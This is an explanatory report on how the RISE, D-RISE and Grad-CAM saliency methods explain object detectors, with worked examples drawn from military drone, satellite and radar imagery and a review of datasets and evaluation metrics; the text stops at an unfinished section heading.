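# Explaining object detectors in military imagery: the RISE and Grad-CAM saliency methods

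## Object detectors, military images and saliency maps

An object detector is a computer model that finds objects in an image and outputs, for each one, a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), a class such as "truck" or "tank", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Armed forces and their suppliers study these models for finding vehicles, ships and people in drone, aircraft and satellite images, a task they call automatic target detection and recognition. Current detectors are deep neural networks with millions of learned weights, and a person cannot tell from the weights why the model produced a particular box. A saliency map partly explains an output of the model with a heatmap that scores each pixel of the image by its importance to that output.

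RISE and Grad-CAM are two methods for making saliency maps. RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes. Grad-CAM uses gradients inside the network, which measure how much an output score changes when an internal value changes very slightly. Researchers developed both methods for image classifiers, which assign class probabilities to a whole image, and later adapted them to detectors. Adapting them takes some work because of how a detector produces its boxes.

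### From image to detection

Suppose a detector receives a 640 by 640 pixel frame of drone video showing two trucks parked close together at the edge of a wood. It first passes the frame through a stack of convolutional layers. Each layer slides small filters across its input and records how well the pattern at each position matches each filter. This produces grids of numbers called feature maps, each showing where one learned pattern occurs in the image. Early feature maps tend to mark edges and patches of colour, while deeper ones tend to mark larger structures such as a wheel or the outline of a cab. The grids also shrink with depth. If each cell of a deep feature map covers 32 by 32 pixels, the map has 20 by 20 cells, and a truck 25 pixels long can fit inside a single cell.

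From the feature maps the detector computes proposals, the many candidate boxes that it has not yet sorted. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, write each proposal as a vector with three parts:

$$d_i = [L_i, O_i, P_i]$$

Here $L_i$ gives the coordinates of the box corners, $O_i$ is an "objectness" score (the probability that the box contains an object of any class), and $P_i$ lists a probability for each class the detector can predict. Some detectors have no separate objectness score. For detectors that have one, a detection's confidence is usually the objectness multiplied by the highest class probability.

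Most proposals are useless. Suppose the frame yields four: two for the left truck with confidences 0.92 and 0.81, one for the right truck at 0.77, and one around a bush at 0.12. A confidence threshold of 0.25 removes the bush. The detector then removes duplicates with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it heavily, and repeats with the next most confident remaining box. This removes the 0.81 box because it covers nearly the same pixels as the 0.92 box. The right truck's box barely touches the left truck's, so it stays, leaving one detection for each truck.

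In a two-stage detector, one part of the network marks regions likely to contain an object, and another classifies each region and adjusts its box. *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025), a review, traces this family from R-CNN, which ran a convolutional network separately on about 2,000 regions per image, to Faster R-CNN, which computes the feature maps once and uses them in both stages. A one-stage detector predicts boxes and classes in a single pass, without a separate search for regions. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") divides the image into a grid and predicts boxes from each cell, while SSD predicts from several feature maps of different resolutions so that large and small objects each have a suitable grid. According to the review, two-stage detectors are generally somewhat more accurate, one-stage detectors are faster, and the original YOLO is weak on small or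 crowded objects.

The contrast between one-stage and two-stage detectors is becoming dated. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens et al., 2026) compared eight detector families on military footage, none of them a classic two-stage model. Six were versions of YOLO, and two belonged to the DETR family, which uses a transformer (a network built on attention instead of convolution alone) to predict the whole set of objects at once. Neither DETR models nor YOLOv10 need non-maximum suppression. An explanation method designed for one detector architecture may therefore need changes to work with another.

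### Measuring the overlap of two boxes

The procedure for removing duplicates depends on a measure of overlap. The standard one is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. If two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels are offset sideways by 2 pixels, they share 8 × 10 = 80 pixels and together cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120, so the IoU is 80/120 = 0.67. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels with the same offset share 9,800 pixels and cover 10,200, which gives an IoU of 0.96. If one of the small boxes is also shifted down by 2 pixels, the shared area falls to 64 pixels and the IoU to 0.47.

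Benchmarks count a detection as correct only if its IoU with the hand-labelled box passes a threshold, so a small object leaves a detector little room for error. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues, 2026) reports results at a lenient threshold of 0.5, which mostly tests whether the class is right, and also averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which also tests the position of the box. Average precision runs from 0 to 100% and is higher when a detector finds more of the labelled objects and adds fewer false ones. In the benchmark by Liezenga and colleagues, no detector reached 10% average precision under the stricter, averaged measure on small objects (less than 32 by 32 pixels) filmed from the air. The same detectors, used without further training, all scored at least 41% on large people and vehicles.

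Some of the failures arguably matter little in practice. In one case, the labelled box included a tank's gun barrel, but the predicted box stopped at the hull. This lowered the IoU, although an operator would care mainly that the detector had found the tank.

### The images, and why so few are public

Drone video consists of ordinary colour images taken from an unusual position. The drone's height changes during flight, so a vehicle that fills much of one frame may shrink to a few dozen pixels in another. According to *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026), KIIT-MiTA, a public set of drone images with seven military classes, shows the typical difficulties of small objects, varying altitude and cluttered backgrounds. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) object that the set does not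 reflect the variety of real conditions, and they extend their own work to thermal and night-vision images.

A thermal infrared camera records the heat objects give off. It works in darkness, and a warm engine stands out from cold ground. However, a thermal image has only one brightness channel, compared with three colour channels in a colour photograph, and usually shows less surface detail. Satellite images show wide areas from nearly overhead, so one image may contain many ships or vehicles, each appearing very small.

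Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out radar pulses from a series of positions along the sensor's path, and a computer combines the echoes into an image. As *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) explains, each pixel holds the energy of the echo and information about its timing; analysts often drop the timing and keep a greyscale picture of echo strength. Radar works in any weather, by day or night. Its pictures resemble dim, grainy photographs, but a bright spot marks a surface that reflects radar well, which need not be the part of a vehicle that a person would recognise. Such differences between sensors also affect what a saliency map shows.

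The best-known SAR collection is MSTAR, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released in the late 1990s. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) describes it as the first public dataset for recognising targets in SAR images, and *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) reports that it contains more than 8,000 target images of 128 by 128 pixels. Each image is centred on the vehicle, so a model only has to classify the vehicle, not find it. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) showed that a network can identify most of the vehicles from the surrounding ground alone, which makes the test easier than it looks.

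Military images are scarce because armed forces restrict access to operational imagery, and because recording every type of vehicle at all relevant distances, angles and settings is expensive or impossible, as Fokkinga and colleagues note. Even though they work at TNO, a Dutch research institute with a defence branch, they relied on 959 photographs from the web for 15 classes of vehicle, with 24 per class for training. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) notes that military vehicles also appear online less often than everyday subjects such as dogs. One of its own test sets comes from frames of just three public videos from Ukraine. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of attacks on military detectors, built its own set of 1,456 images from public sources. The cost of collecting and labelling radar data adds to the scarcity. *M4-SAR* (2025) also lists the accidental inclusion of military zones among the ethical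 risks of such collections, which gives compilers of public data a reason to leave those places out.

Better data exist but are not public. STORE, a European Defence Fund project, filmed tanks, armoured carriers and howitzers from drones and from the ground at sites in France and Norway. Only the project's partners may use the footage, so nobody else can reproduce experiments or saliency maps based on it.

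| Dataset | Images | Objects | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS COCO, for comparison | 328,000 everyday photographs | 91 everyday classes | Liezenga and colleagues |
| STORE, selection for the benchmark | 3,316 video frames | people; military and civilian vehicles | Liezenga and colleagues |
| TNO's web collection | 959 colour photographs | 15 classes of military vehicle | Fokkinga and colleagues |
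| MilCivVeh | 1,456 pictures from public sources | civilian cars, military trucks, tanks | *AutoDetect* |
| MSTAR | over 8,000 SAR images | 10 classes of military vehicle | *Soft Segmented Randomization* |
| ATRNet-STAR | 97,375 SAR images | 40 types of civilian vehicle | Shaya |

Many developers therefore start from a detector trained on civilian photographs. Liezenga and colleagues found that this does not yet work well enough. The best such model reached 29.3% average precision on STORE at the lenient threshold, and they concluded that training on military images remains crucial. Developers who have to move a detector from one kind of image to another have good reason to check which pixels it uses.

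### Why a detector is harder to explain than a classifier

A classifier gives one probability for each class. To explain why it labelled a picture "tank", a method can find which pixels raise or lower a single number, the tank probability. Nearly all early saliency methods work this way.

A detector has no such obvious number. Petsiuk and colleagues, who extended RISE to detectors as D-RISE, point out that the model produces many proposals for each image and that these can change greatly when the image changes. If we hide the left truck's cab, the detector returns a new list of boxes without indicating which one corresponds to the original box for that truck. An explanation method needs a rule for finding that box before it can measure the effect of hiding the cab.

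The box also needs explaining, because the pixels that determine the class may differ from those that determine the box's edges. A turret might be enough to identify a tank, while the tip of the barrel determines how far the box extends, so a map of the class probability alone would leave out the barrel. Vehicles that the detector misses altogether may most need an explanation, but there is no final detection to start from.

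### What a saliency map does and does not tell

A saliency map indicates which pixels in one image mattered more than others to one output of one model. Taskin, Aptoula and Ertürk (2023), in *Explainable AI for Earth Observation*, class saliency maps among the "local" methods, which describe a model's behaviour around a single input and may not hold for its behaviour in general. For example, a map that highlights the tracks of one tank does not prove that the detector relies on tracks for all tanks.

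A saliency map also doesn't explain why a region mattered. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) shows a photograph of sheep in which a classifier also reported a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep. The paper suggests that the training data may have contained few black sheep, which is plausible but can't be read from the map. Someone reading a map over a military image also has to infer why a region mattered, usually with less knowledge of the training data.

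A saliency map does not show whether a detection is correct, since a false detection has important pixels too. Software also commonly stretches the colours of each map over the full scale, so a red area appears even if no region had much influence on the output. A map should have high faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what the model actually used. A map that looks sensible to a person may not be faithful.

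### Black-box and white-box methods

Black-box methods need only the model's inputs and outputs. RISE, for example, feeds altered images to the model and records the outputs. White-box methods, such as Grad-CAM, need the model's internal values or gradients.

Petsiuk and colleagues describe a trade-off between black-box and white-box methods. Black-box methods are typically slower because they run the model many times for each explanation, but they need little adaptation for new detectors and work on proprietary models whose internals are inaccessible. This access to proprietary models could matter to a defence ministry that buys a detector it cannot inspect. White-box methods are faster and suit large image collections or real-time use, but they rely on assumptions about the network's design that can fail for a different architecture.

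Authors use "black-box" and "white-box" differently. Some call a method black-box if it works on any network that supplies gradients. This report follows the D-RISE paper and calls a method black-box only if it needs no access to the model's internals. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad apply the terms to models instead, calling a short decision tree white-box and every deep network black-box. Grad-CAM, a white-box method under this report's definition, is therefore a tool for black-box models in their usage.

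### Three ways to score a map

The pointing game asks whether the hottest pixel of a map falls on the object. If the pixel lies inside the hand-labelled region it counts as a hit, otherwise as a miss, and the accuracy is

$$\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

The RISE paper computed this with labelled boxes and averaged it over the classes. The D-RISE paper also used exact outlines, which are stricter because a box around a tank includes a lot of ground.

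The deletion score tests the map against the model itself. One ranks the pixels by their claimed importance, sets the top few to zero, runs the model again and records its score, and continues until nothing is left of the image. Plotting the score against the fraction of pixels removed gives a curve, and the deletion score is the area under it. If the map has found the pixels the model depends on, the curve drops early and the area is small. Suppose a detection starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 as one removes a quarter of the pixels at a time. Adding up the four strips under the curve gives

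$$0.25 \times \left(\tfrac{0.9}{2} + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + \tfrac{0}{2}\right) \approx 0.31$$

A worse map of the same detection might produce 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, for an area of 0.59.

The insertion score reverses this procedure. One starts from an image without usable detail, restores the pixels in order of importance and again takes the area under the curve, but here a larger area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues start RISE's insertion test with a heavily blurred copy because patches on a plain background can create false evidence, such as an oval patch that a classifier may label a balloon. For deletion they use a constant value, since a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

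For a classifier, the curve tracks the probability of one class. For detectors, the D-RISE paper replaces this probability with a similarity score between the original detection and the best-matching proposal in the altered image, so the curve also falls when the box moves away from its original position. All three scores have weaknesses. For example, the pointing game gives a low score to a map that correctly shows a detector relying on the background.

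### The DARPA program behind RISE

The RISE and D-RISE papers both acknowledge partial support from DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) program. DARPA formulated the program in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to the retrospective *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021). According to DARPA's program page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the program aimed to produce models that are easier to explain without a loss of accuracy, and to enable users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" them. The intended users included intelligence analysts who must decide which of a system's findings to pursue. Eleven teams developed techniques. One of them, led by the University of California, Berkeley, included Boston University, whose researchers developed RISE. That team planned to test on the satellite image set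 xView, but the experiments in the two papers used everyday photographs.

In the 2018 RISE paper, Petsiuk and colleagues argued for keeping people out of the evaluation of explanations, because a person's idea of the important pixels may differ from what the model used. A year later, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha insisted that an explanation's effectiveness depends on how it helps users, which only experiments with people can measure. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different properties. The deletion and insertion metrics are meant to measure whether a map is faithful to the detector, and a map can pass that test without helping an operator reject false detections.

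## How RISE scores pixels by random masking

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) runs a classifier on several thousand copies of an image, each with different random parts hidden. Parts that tend to be visible when the class probability is high get a high value in the saliency map. The method works with any model that returns one number per image. Petsiuk and colleagues also tried it on a captioning model, using the probability of a single word, and obtained separate maps for "horse" and "carriage" from one photograph. The detector version uses the same procedure but replaces the class probability with a score for one detection.

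### Importance as an average score

Let $I$ be the image and $f$ the model's score for the class in question. A mask $M$ has the value 1 at pixels it keeps and 0 at pixels it hides, and $I \odot M$ is the image multiplied by the mask, pixel by pixel. RISE defines the importance of a pixel $\lambda$ as the expected score given that the pixel is visible:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\,]$$

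In other words, one takes all the masks that leave the pixel visible and averages the scores they produce. Writing the expectation as a sum over every possible mask $m$ gives

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{P[M(\lambda)=1]} \sum_m f(I \odot m)\; m(\lambda)\; P[M=m]$$

The factor $m(\lambda)$ is 0 for any mask that hides the pixel, so those masks add nothing to the sum. Because $M(\lambda)$ is either 0 or 1, the probability that the pixel is visible equals the expected value $\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]$.

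Nobody can compute this sum for a real image. As Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, point out, an exact answer requires the model's output for every subset of the image's parts, and $d$ parts have $2^d$ subsets. Even if we divide the image into only 49 cells, there are about 560 trillion masks. RISE therefore draws $N$ masks at random and uses the estimate

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_i(\lambda)\, f(I \odot M_i)}{N\, \mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]}$$

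The saliency map is a sum of the masks, each weighted by the model's score for the masked image. RISE turns this sum into an average by dividing it by $N$ times the expected mask, which is the expected number of times each pixel is visible.

### An example with four cells

With four cells there are only 16 masks, so we can work out the exact map by hand. Suppose cell A shows the cab of a truck, B shows its cargo bed, and C and D show grass. The classifier's score for "truck" is 0.9 if A and B are both visible, 0.6 if A is visible without B, and 0.1 otherwise. Each cell is visible with probability 0.5, so all 16 masks are equally likely.

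| Truck cells visible | Number of masks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 0.9 |
| A only | 4 | 0.6 |
| B only | 4 | 0.1 |
| neither | 4 | 0.1 |

Eight masks show A. Four of them score 0.9 and four score 0.6, so the importance of A is 0.75. Eight masks show B, four scoring 0.9 and four scoring 0.1, which gives 0.50. Of the eight masks that show C, two also show both truck cells, two show only A, and four do not show A:

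$$S(C) = \frac{2 \times 0.9 + 2 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.1}{8} = 0.425$$

The same holds for D. The grass has no effect on the classifier, yet its importance is 0.425, the average score over all 16 masks. We therefore can't interpret a value of 0.425 without comparing it with the other cells in the same map. Here, A is 0.325 above the grass and B is only 0.075 above it.

The values RISE gives to irrelevant pixels also change from image to image. Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, ran RISE on photographs of traffic signs and found values from 0.016 to 0.023 in one map and from 0.375 to 0.550 in another. The least important pixel in the second map scored about 16 times as high as the most important pixel in the first, so no fixed threshold can separate relevant pixels from irrelevant ones across images.

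Their remedy is to subtract the average score over the masks that hide the pixel. In the truck example this gives 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65 for A, 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15 for B, and exactly 0 for the grass. Zero now means that a pixel has no effect on the score on average, and negative values mark pixels that lower it. In a photograph classified as "suit", the area around the necktie was negative. The subtraction doesn't change the order of the pixels in an exact map, because the ordinary RISE value is the overall average score plus a fixed multiple of the corrected value. Covert and colleagues describe a similar quantity from game theory, the Banzhaf value, which is the average outcome with a player minus the average outcome without that player. RISE uses only the first of these averages.

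### How RISE makes its masks

Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons against the simplest way to make a random mask, which is to decide separately for each pixel whether to hide it. Small scattered changes to pixel values can sharply alter a network's output, even when they hide nothing important. Masking pixels independently also allows $2^{224 \times 224}$ different masks for a 224 by 224 pixel image, and the more masks are possible, the more samples a good estimate needs.

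RISE starts with a small grid, by default 7 by 7 cells, and keeps each cell visible with probability 0.5. It then enlarges the grid with bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of neighbouring cells so that the mask fades gradually from visible to hidden. Without this blending, the masked image would contain sharp edges that are not in the original, and the final map would look blocky. For a 224-pixel image, each cell becomes 32 pixels wide. RISE enlarges the mask to 256 by 256 pixels, one cell larger than the image in each dimension, and cuts out a 224 by 224 window at a random position, so the cell boundaries shift from one mask to the next.

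The random shift matters because a cell boundary can cut an important object in two. Sakowicz (2022), in *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods*, calls this "feature slicing" and demonstrates it on a photograph of several goldfish. He placed each fish in its own cell, then redrew the cells so that a boundary ran through the fish with the highest importance. Its importance fell and another fish scored highest on the map, although neither the photograph nor the classifier had changed. His demonstration used fixed, irregular cells, and random shifts weaken the effect in RISE.

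Because of blending, many pixels end up with mask values between 0 and 1, so RISE dims them without removing them. When Sakowicz dimmed 50 whole photographs to 40% of their original brightness, the classifier still ranked the correct class first in 90% of cases. A mask with half its cells switched off may therefore leave much more than half of the image usable.

Fully hidden pixels usually take on the average colour of the classifier's training images, because RISE applies the mask after that average has been subtracted from the input. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, compared this fill with black, grey, white and a blurred copy of the image. In one photograph, the map highlighted a bird's left wing with one fill and its feet with another. Random noise is an unlikely cause, because they had excluded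 images whose maps varied too much between runs. Choosing a fill is harder still for thermal and radar images, where a dark pixel has a physical meaning.

### Sampling noise and cost

Because RISE uses a random sample of masks, two runs on the same image give different maps. In the truck example, with 100 masks, the estimated difference between B and the grass cell C would have a standard error of about 0.077, slightly more than the true difference of 0.075, so about one map in six would score the cargo bed below the grass. With 8,000 masks, the standard error falls below 0.009. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, so halving it takes four times as many masks.

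Some of the noise comes from dividing by the expected number of appearances rather than the actual number. If a cell is visible in 55 masks out of 100 instead of 50, its value is roughly 10% too high, whether or not the cell affects the model's output. Irrelevant cells also gain score when they are visible together with relevant ones, and this evens out only over many masks.

Separate runs can need many masks before their maps agree. In a test on weather models, *GeoXplain* (2026) found that maps from independent sets of 32 masks had an average correlation of about 0.06, which rose to 0.68 with 1,024 masks. The test covered nine cases, and the paper treats the results as preliminary.

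The evidence on whether repeated runs of RISE agree is mixed for photographs. Brunke and colleagues ran RISE three times on each of 1,000 ImageNet images with 32,768 masks per run, about four times the number in the original paper. By their criterion, the three maps agreed for only 389 images. Sakowicz ran it three times on 50,000 images with 8,000 masks and found an average similarity of 0.9996 out of a maximum of 1. The two studies measured agreement differently, which may explain much of the gap. A similarity index can be close to 1 for two nearly flat maps even if their peaks lie in different places, and Brunke and colleagues chose their cut-off from the distribution of their own results. They concluded that methods of this kind "should not be used in practice". That seems too strong for evidence from a single classifier, but it would be sensible to run RISE at least twice before relying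 on a detail of its map.

A single RISE run already takes a lot of computation, and repeated runs multiply it. Petsiuk and colleagues settled by trial on 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, two widely used convolutional classifiers. A model that processes 200 images per second would need 40 seconds to produce one map with 8,000 masks, and about 11 hours to produce maps for 1,000 video frames. The three-run check by Brunke and colleagues would take such a model eight minutes per image. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge the heavy computation and suggest that choosing masks more cleverly could reduce it.

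### Grid size and the share of visible cells

A map can't show much detail smaller than a grid cell. With the standard settings, a truck 25 pixels long is smaller than one cell, so RISE may find the truck but will hardly separate its cab from its cargo bed. A finer grid allows more detail but needs more masks. Sakowicz found that grids coarser than about 6 by 6 produce maps that stabilize quickly but are blurry, while grids finer than 12 by 12 produce noisy maps unless one uses more than 10,000 masks. Small cells also make it less likely that a single mask reveals a whole feature.

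Brunke and colleagues tried grids between 3 and 7 cells wide on photographs of dogs. The finer grids separated the individual dogs better, but they increased agreement between runs in one photograph and reduced it in another. The researchers found no rule linking the best grid to the size of the object. A user who doesn't know the right setting has to try several, and may then have to choose between stable maps that disagree.

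The share of visible cells has a similar effect. Sakowicz recommends keeping 20% to 50% of cells visible. If most of the image is always visible, the score barely changes, so RISE has little to measure. If almost everything is hidden, many masks are wasted. For example, with a 4 by 4 grid and a 12.5% chance of keeping each cell, more than one mask in ten hides the entire image.

A high share of visible cells can also make a necessary part look unimportant. In a classifier whose class probabilities must add up to 1, evidence for one class takes probability away from the others. Sakowicz shows a photograph of a bull mastiff in which the dog's eyes and snout scored as the least important area, apparently because pugs and Shih Tzus have similar faces. When he hid more of the image in each mask, this low-scoring area disappeared. A classifier that distinguishes between two tanks with similar hulls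 could produce the same pattern.

### When either of two parts is enough

RISE can understate evidence that appears more than once in an image. Suppose now that the classifier's score is 0.9 if the mask leaves the cab or the cargo bed visible, and 0.1 only if it hides both. A and B each get an importance of 0.9. The grass gets 0.70, since three quarters of the masks show at least one part of the truck. The gap between the truck and the grass is therefore 0.20, compared with 0.40 if the cab alone had determined the score. Methods that hide one part at a time do worse, because hiding only the cab or only the cargo bed doesn't change the score, so both parts appear irrelevant. Covert and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of removing features individually.

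The contrast shrinks quickly as the number of interchangeable parts grows. With five parts, any one of which is enough, it falls to 0.025, which sampling noise can easily obscure. Brunke and colleagues had this problem with a photograph of several goldfish. With half the cells visible, nearly every mask left at least one fish in view, so the score stayed high, and three runs with 32,768 masks each gave three different maps. The maps agreed once the researchers reduced the share of visible cells to 10%. In the five-part example, the same change raises the contrast from 0.025 to 0.47. An aerial picture of a vehicle column might also need a lower share of visible cells if the model only has to report that vehicles are present.

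### Results on everyday photographs

Petsiuk and colleagues tested RISE on the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared it with Grad-CAM and two black-box methods, sliding window and LIME. The sliding-window method moves a 64-by-64-pixel square across the image and records how the score changes at each position. LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels, hides random sets of patches, and fits a simple linear model to the scores.

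| Method | ResNet50 deletion (lower is better) | ResNet50 insertion (higher is better) | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE had the best score in every column, but it used the most computation. It used 4,000 or 8,000 masks per image, while LIME used 1,000 samples and the sliding window about 440 positions. Part of RISE's lead over the other black-box methods may therefore come from using more samples. The deletion and insertion metrics also hide pixels, as RISE does, which could favour it over Grad-CAM.

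The pointing game results were less one-sided. On PASCAL VOC, another set of everyday photographs, RISE hit the labelled object in 87.3% of cases with VGG16, compared with 80.0% for the best white-box method tested. With ResNet50, RISE reached 88.9% and came third, behind CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, which reached 90.6%. The test did not include Grad-CAM.

Sakowicz later repeated the ImageNet test of RISE with the same settings. His deletion score for ResNet50 was 0.099, slightly better than the published one, but his insertion score was only 0.658 instead of 0.727. He ruled out several causes, including lower numerical precision, but could not explain the drop. This drop is larger than the published lead of RISE over Grad-CAM, 0.050. The rerun makes the size of that lead uncertain but doesn't reverse the ranking, because he did not rerun Grad-CAM, whose score might have dropped by as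 much under his setup.

Averages over thousands of images also hide failures on single images. The average deletion score for ResNet50 varied by only about 0.0005 across the original paper's three runs, but the paper's appendix shows maps in which RISE found the important features and also highlighted scattered patches of background. Petsiuk and colleagues attribute this partly to the limited number of masks and say it happens especially when objects in the image differ in size. Vehicles at different distances appear in different sizes in drone images, but none of these tests included such images.

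## How RISE is extended to explain a detected object

D-RISE (Detector Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) keeps the random masks and the weighted sum of RISE. It weights each mask by how closely the detector's output for the masked image still matches one chosen detection, including the position of its box, rather than by the probability of a class.

### The steps for one detection

Suppose we want to explain why a detector found one particular truck in a column of vehicles. Petsiuk and colleagues first write the detection as a target vector $d_t$ in the same format as a proposal. It contains the corners of the truck's box, an objectness of 1, and a class vector with 1 for "truck" and 0 for every other class. They then generate masks as in RISE and run the detector on each masked image. Every run returns a new list of proposals, and D-RISE compares each proposal $d_j$ with the target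 using a similarity score:

$$s(d_t, d_j) = \text{IoU}(L_t, L_j) \cdot \frac{P_t \cdot P_j}{\|P_t\|\,\|P_j\|} \cdot O_j$$

The IoU measures how much the two boxes overlap. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two class vectors, which is 1 if their class probabilities are in the same proportions and 0 if they have no class in common. For a proposal with probabilities of 0.6 for "truck", 0.3 for "car" and 0.1 for "bus", it is $0.6/\sqrt{0.36+0.09+0.01} \approx 0.88$. The last factor, $O_j$, is the proposal's objectness score. Faster R-CNN doesn't produce this score, so D-RISE omits the factor for that detector.

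The weight of mask $M_i$ is the score of the proposal that matches best, and the saliency map is the weighted sum of the masks:

$$w_i = \max_j s(d_t, d_j), \qquad H_t = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i M_i$$

Suppose one mask hides the truck's rear wheels. The detector still proposes a slightly displaced box for the truck, with an IoU of 0.8, a cosine similarity of 0.95 and an objectness of 0.9, so its score is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.68. The truck behind it produces a proposal with an IoU of 0.3, a cosine similarity of 1.0 and an objectness of 0.95, which scores 0.29. If no other proposal scores higher, the mask gets a weight of 0.68. Another mask might hide the cab and leave no proposal scoring above 0.1, so it would add very little to the map. Over thousands of masks, the cab accumulates more weight than the wheels.

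D-RISE omits RISE's final division by the expected number of times each pixel is visible. This affects only the scale of the map, because every pixel has the same chance of being visible.

### Why the three factors are multiplied

Petsiuk and colleagues chose a product because, like a logical "and", it is low whenever any factor is low, while an average can stay high. Suppose a mask hides the target truck completely but leaves another truck visible at the far end of the column. That truck's proposal has an IoU of 0 with the target, a cosine similarity of 1.0 and an objectness of 0.95. The product of the three is 0, but their average is 0.65, almost as high as the weight in the example above.

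The map can also include pixels that affect only the box, such as the tip of a tank's gun barrel, because hiding them lowers the IoU and therefore the mask's weight. However, the map does not show whether a region mattered for the class, the box or the objectness, because all three are multiplied into a single number. A user who needs to know could compute a separate map for each factor from the same detector runs.

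For small objects, the IoU can dominate the score. If a box 10 pixels wide shifts by 2 pixels both horizontally and vertically, the mask loses about half its weight, while the same shift barely affects a box 100 pixels wide. Maps of distant vehicles may therefore contain more noise from small box movements than maps of near ones.

A weakness of cosine similarity is that it ignores the overall size of the class probabilities. Values of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 give the same similarity, 0.88, as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With YOLOv3, the objectness can still lower the score of a weak proposal. In a detector without objectness, a weak proposal could count as much as a strong one unless the class vector has an entry for "background".

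### Asking about an object the detector missed

A person can also supply the target vector, for example by drawing a box around a truck the detector missed and labelling it "truck". The rest of the procedure is the same. Proposals with too little confidence to become detections still count in the comparison, so D-RISE can measure which parts of the image strengthen or weaken them. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that gradient methods have no output to start from in this case. However, someone must already know about the missed object. If the detector has no proposal near it, all the weights are close to zero and the map is almost all noise.

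D-RISE is a black-box method, but it needs the detector's proposals from before the confidence threshold and non-maximum suppression, which some products do not provide. If a supplier's software returns only final detections, every mask that pushes the confidence below the threshold gets a weight of zero, and an object the detector missed may get zero for every mask.

### Settings and running time

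For most of their maps, Petsiuk and colleagues used 5,000 masks, a grid of 16 by 16 cells and a probability of 0.5 that each cell stays visible. For some, they used a 30 by 30 grid, which gave finer detail but more speckles. In a frame 640 pixels wide, each cell of the 16 by 16 grid is 40 pixels wide, which is wider than many distant vehicles.

On an Nvidia V100, a graphics processor for data centres, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image with YOLOv3 and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN, using 5,000 masks. These times cover all detections in the image, because D-RISE can compare the same proposals with any number of targets. A frame with 20 vehicles therefore takes hardly longer than a frame with one. At this speed, 1,000 video frames would take more than 19 hours with YOLOv3, so D-RISE is too slow for live use but can still be used to study selected frames after a mission.

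### Comparison with gradient methods on everyday photographs

Petsiuk and colleagues compared D-RISE with Grad-CAM and plain gradients on the COCO validation images, using all of YOLOv3's detections. Plain gradients score each pixel by how much a tiny change to it would alter the output.

| Method | Pointing game, boxes | Pointing game, outlines | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
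|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 73.0% | 52.0% | 0.046 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM | 52.3% | 42.1% | 0.076 | 0.405 |
| D-RISE | 96.6% | 84.6% | 0.044 | 0.562 |

D-RISE leads clearly on the pointing game and on insertion, but plain gradients nearly tie with it on deletion, possibly because gradient maps tend to be scattered. Removing their top pixels leaves holes across the image, which can disrupt a network's output even if the holes miss the important parts. A low deletion score would then be weak evidence that the map highlights those parts.

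The comparison also favours D-RISE in two ways. The researchers applied the gradient methods to the class probability alone, while the deletion and insertion scores also penalize changes in the box. And in YOLOv3, Grad-CAM tends to highlight all objects of similar classes at once, which puts it at a disadvantage when an image contains several. The table shows that a classifier method transfers badly to this detector without changes, but not how D-RISE compares with a gradient method designed for detectors.

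### When a neighbouring object becomes the best match

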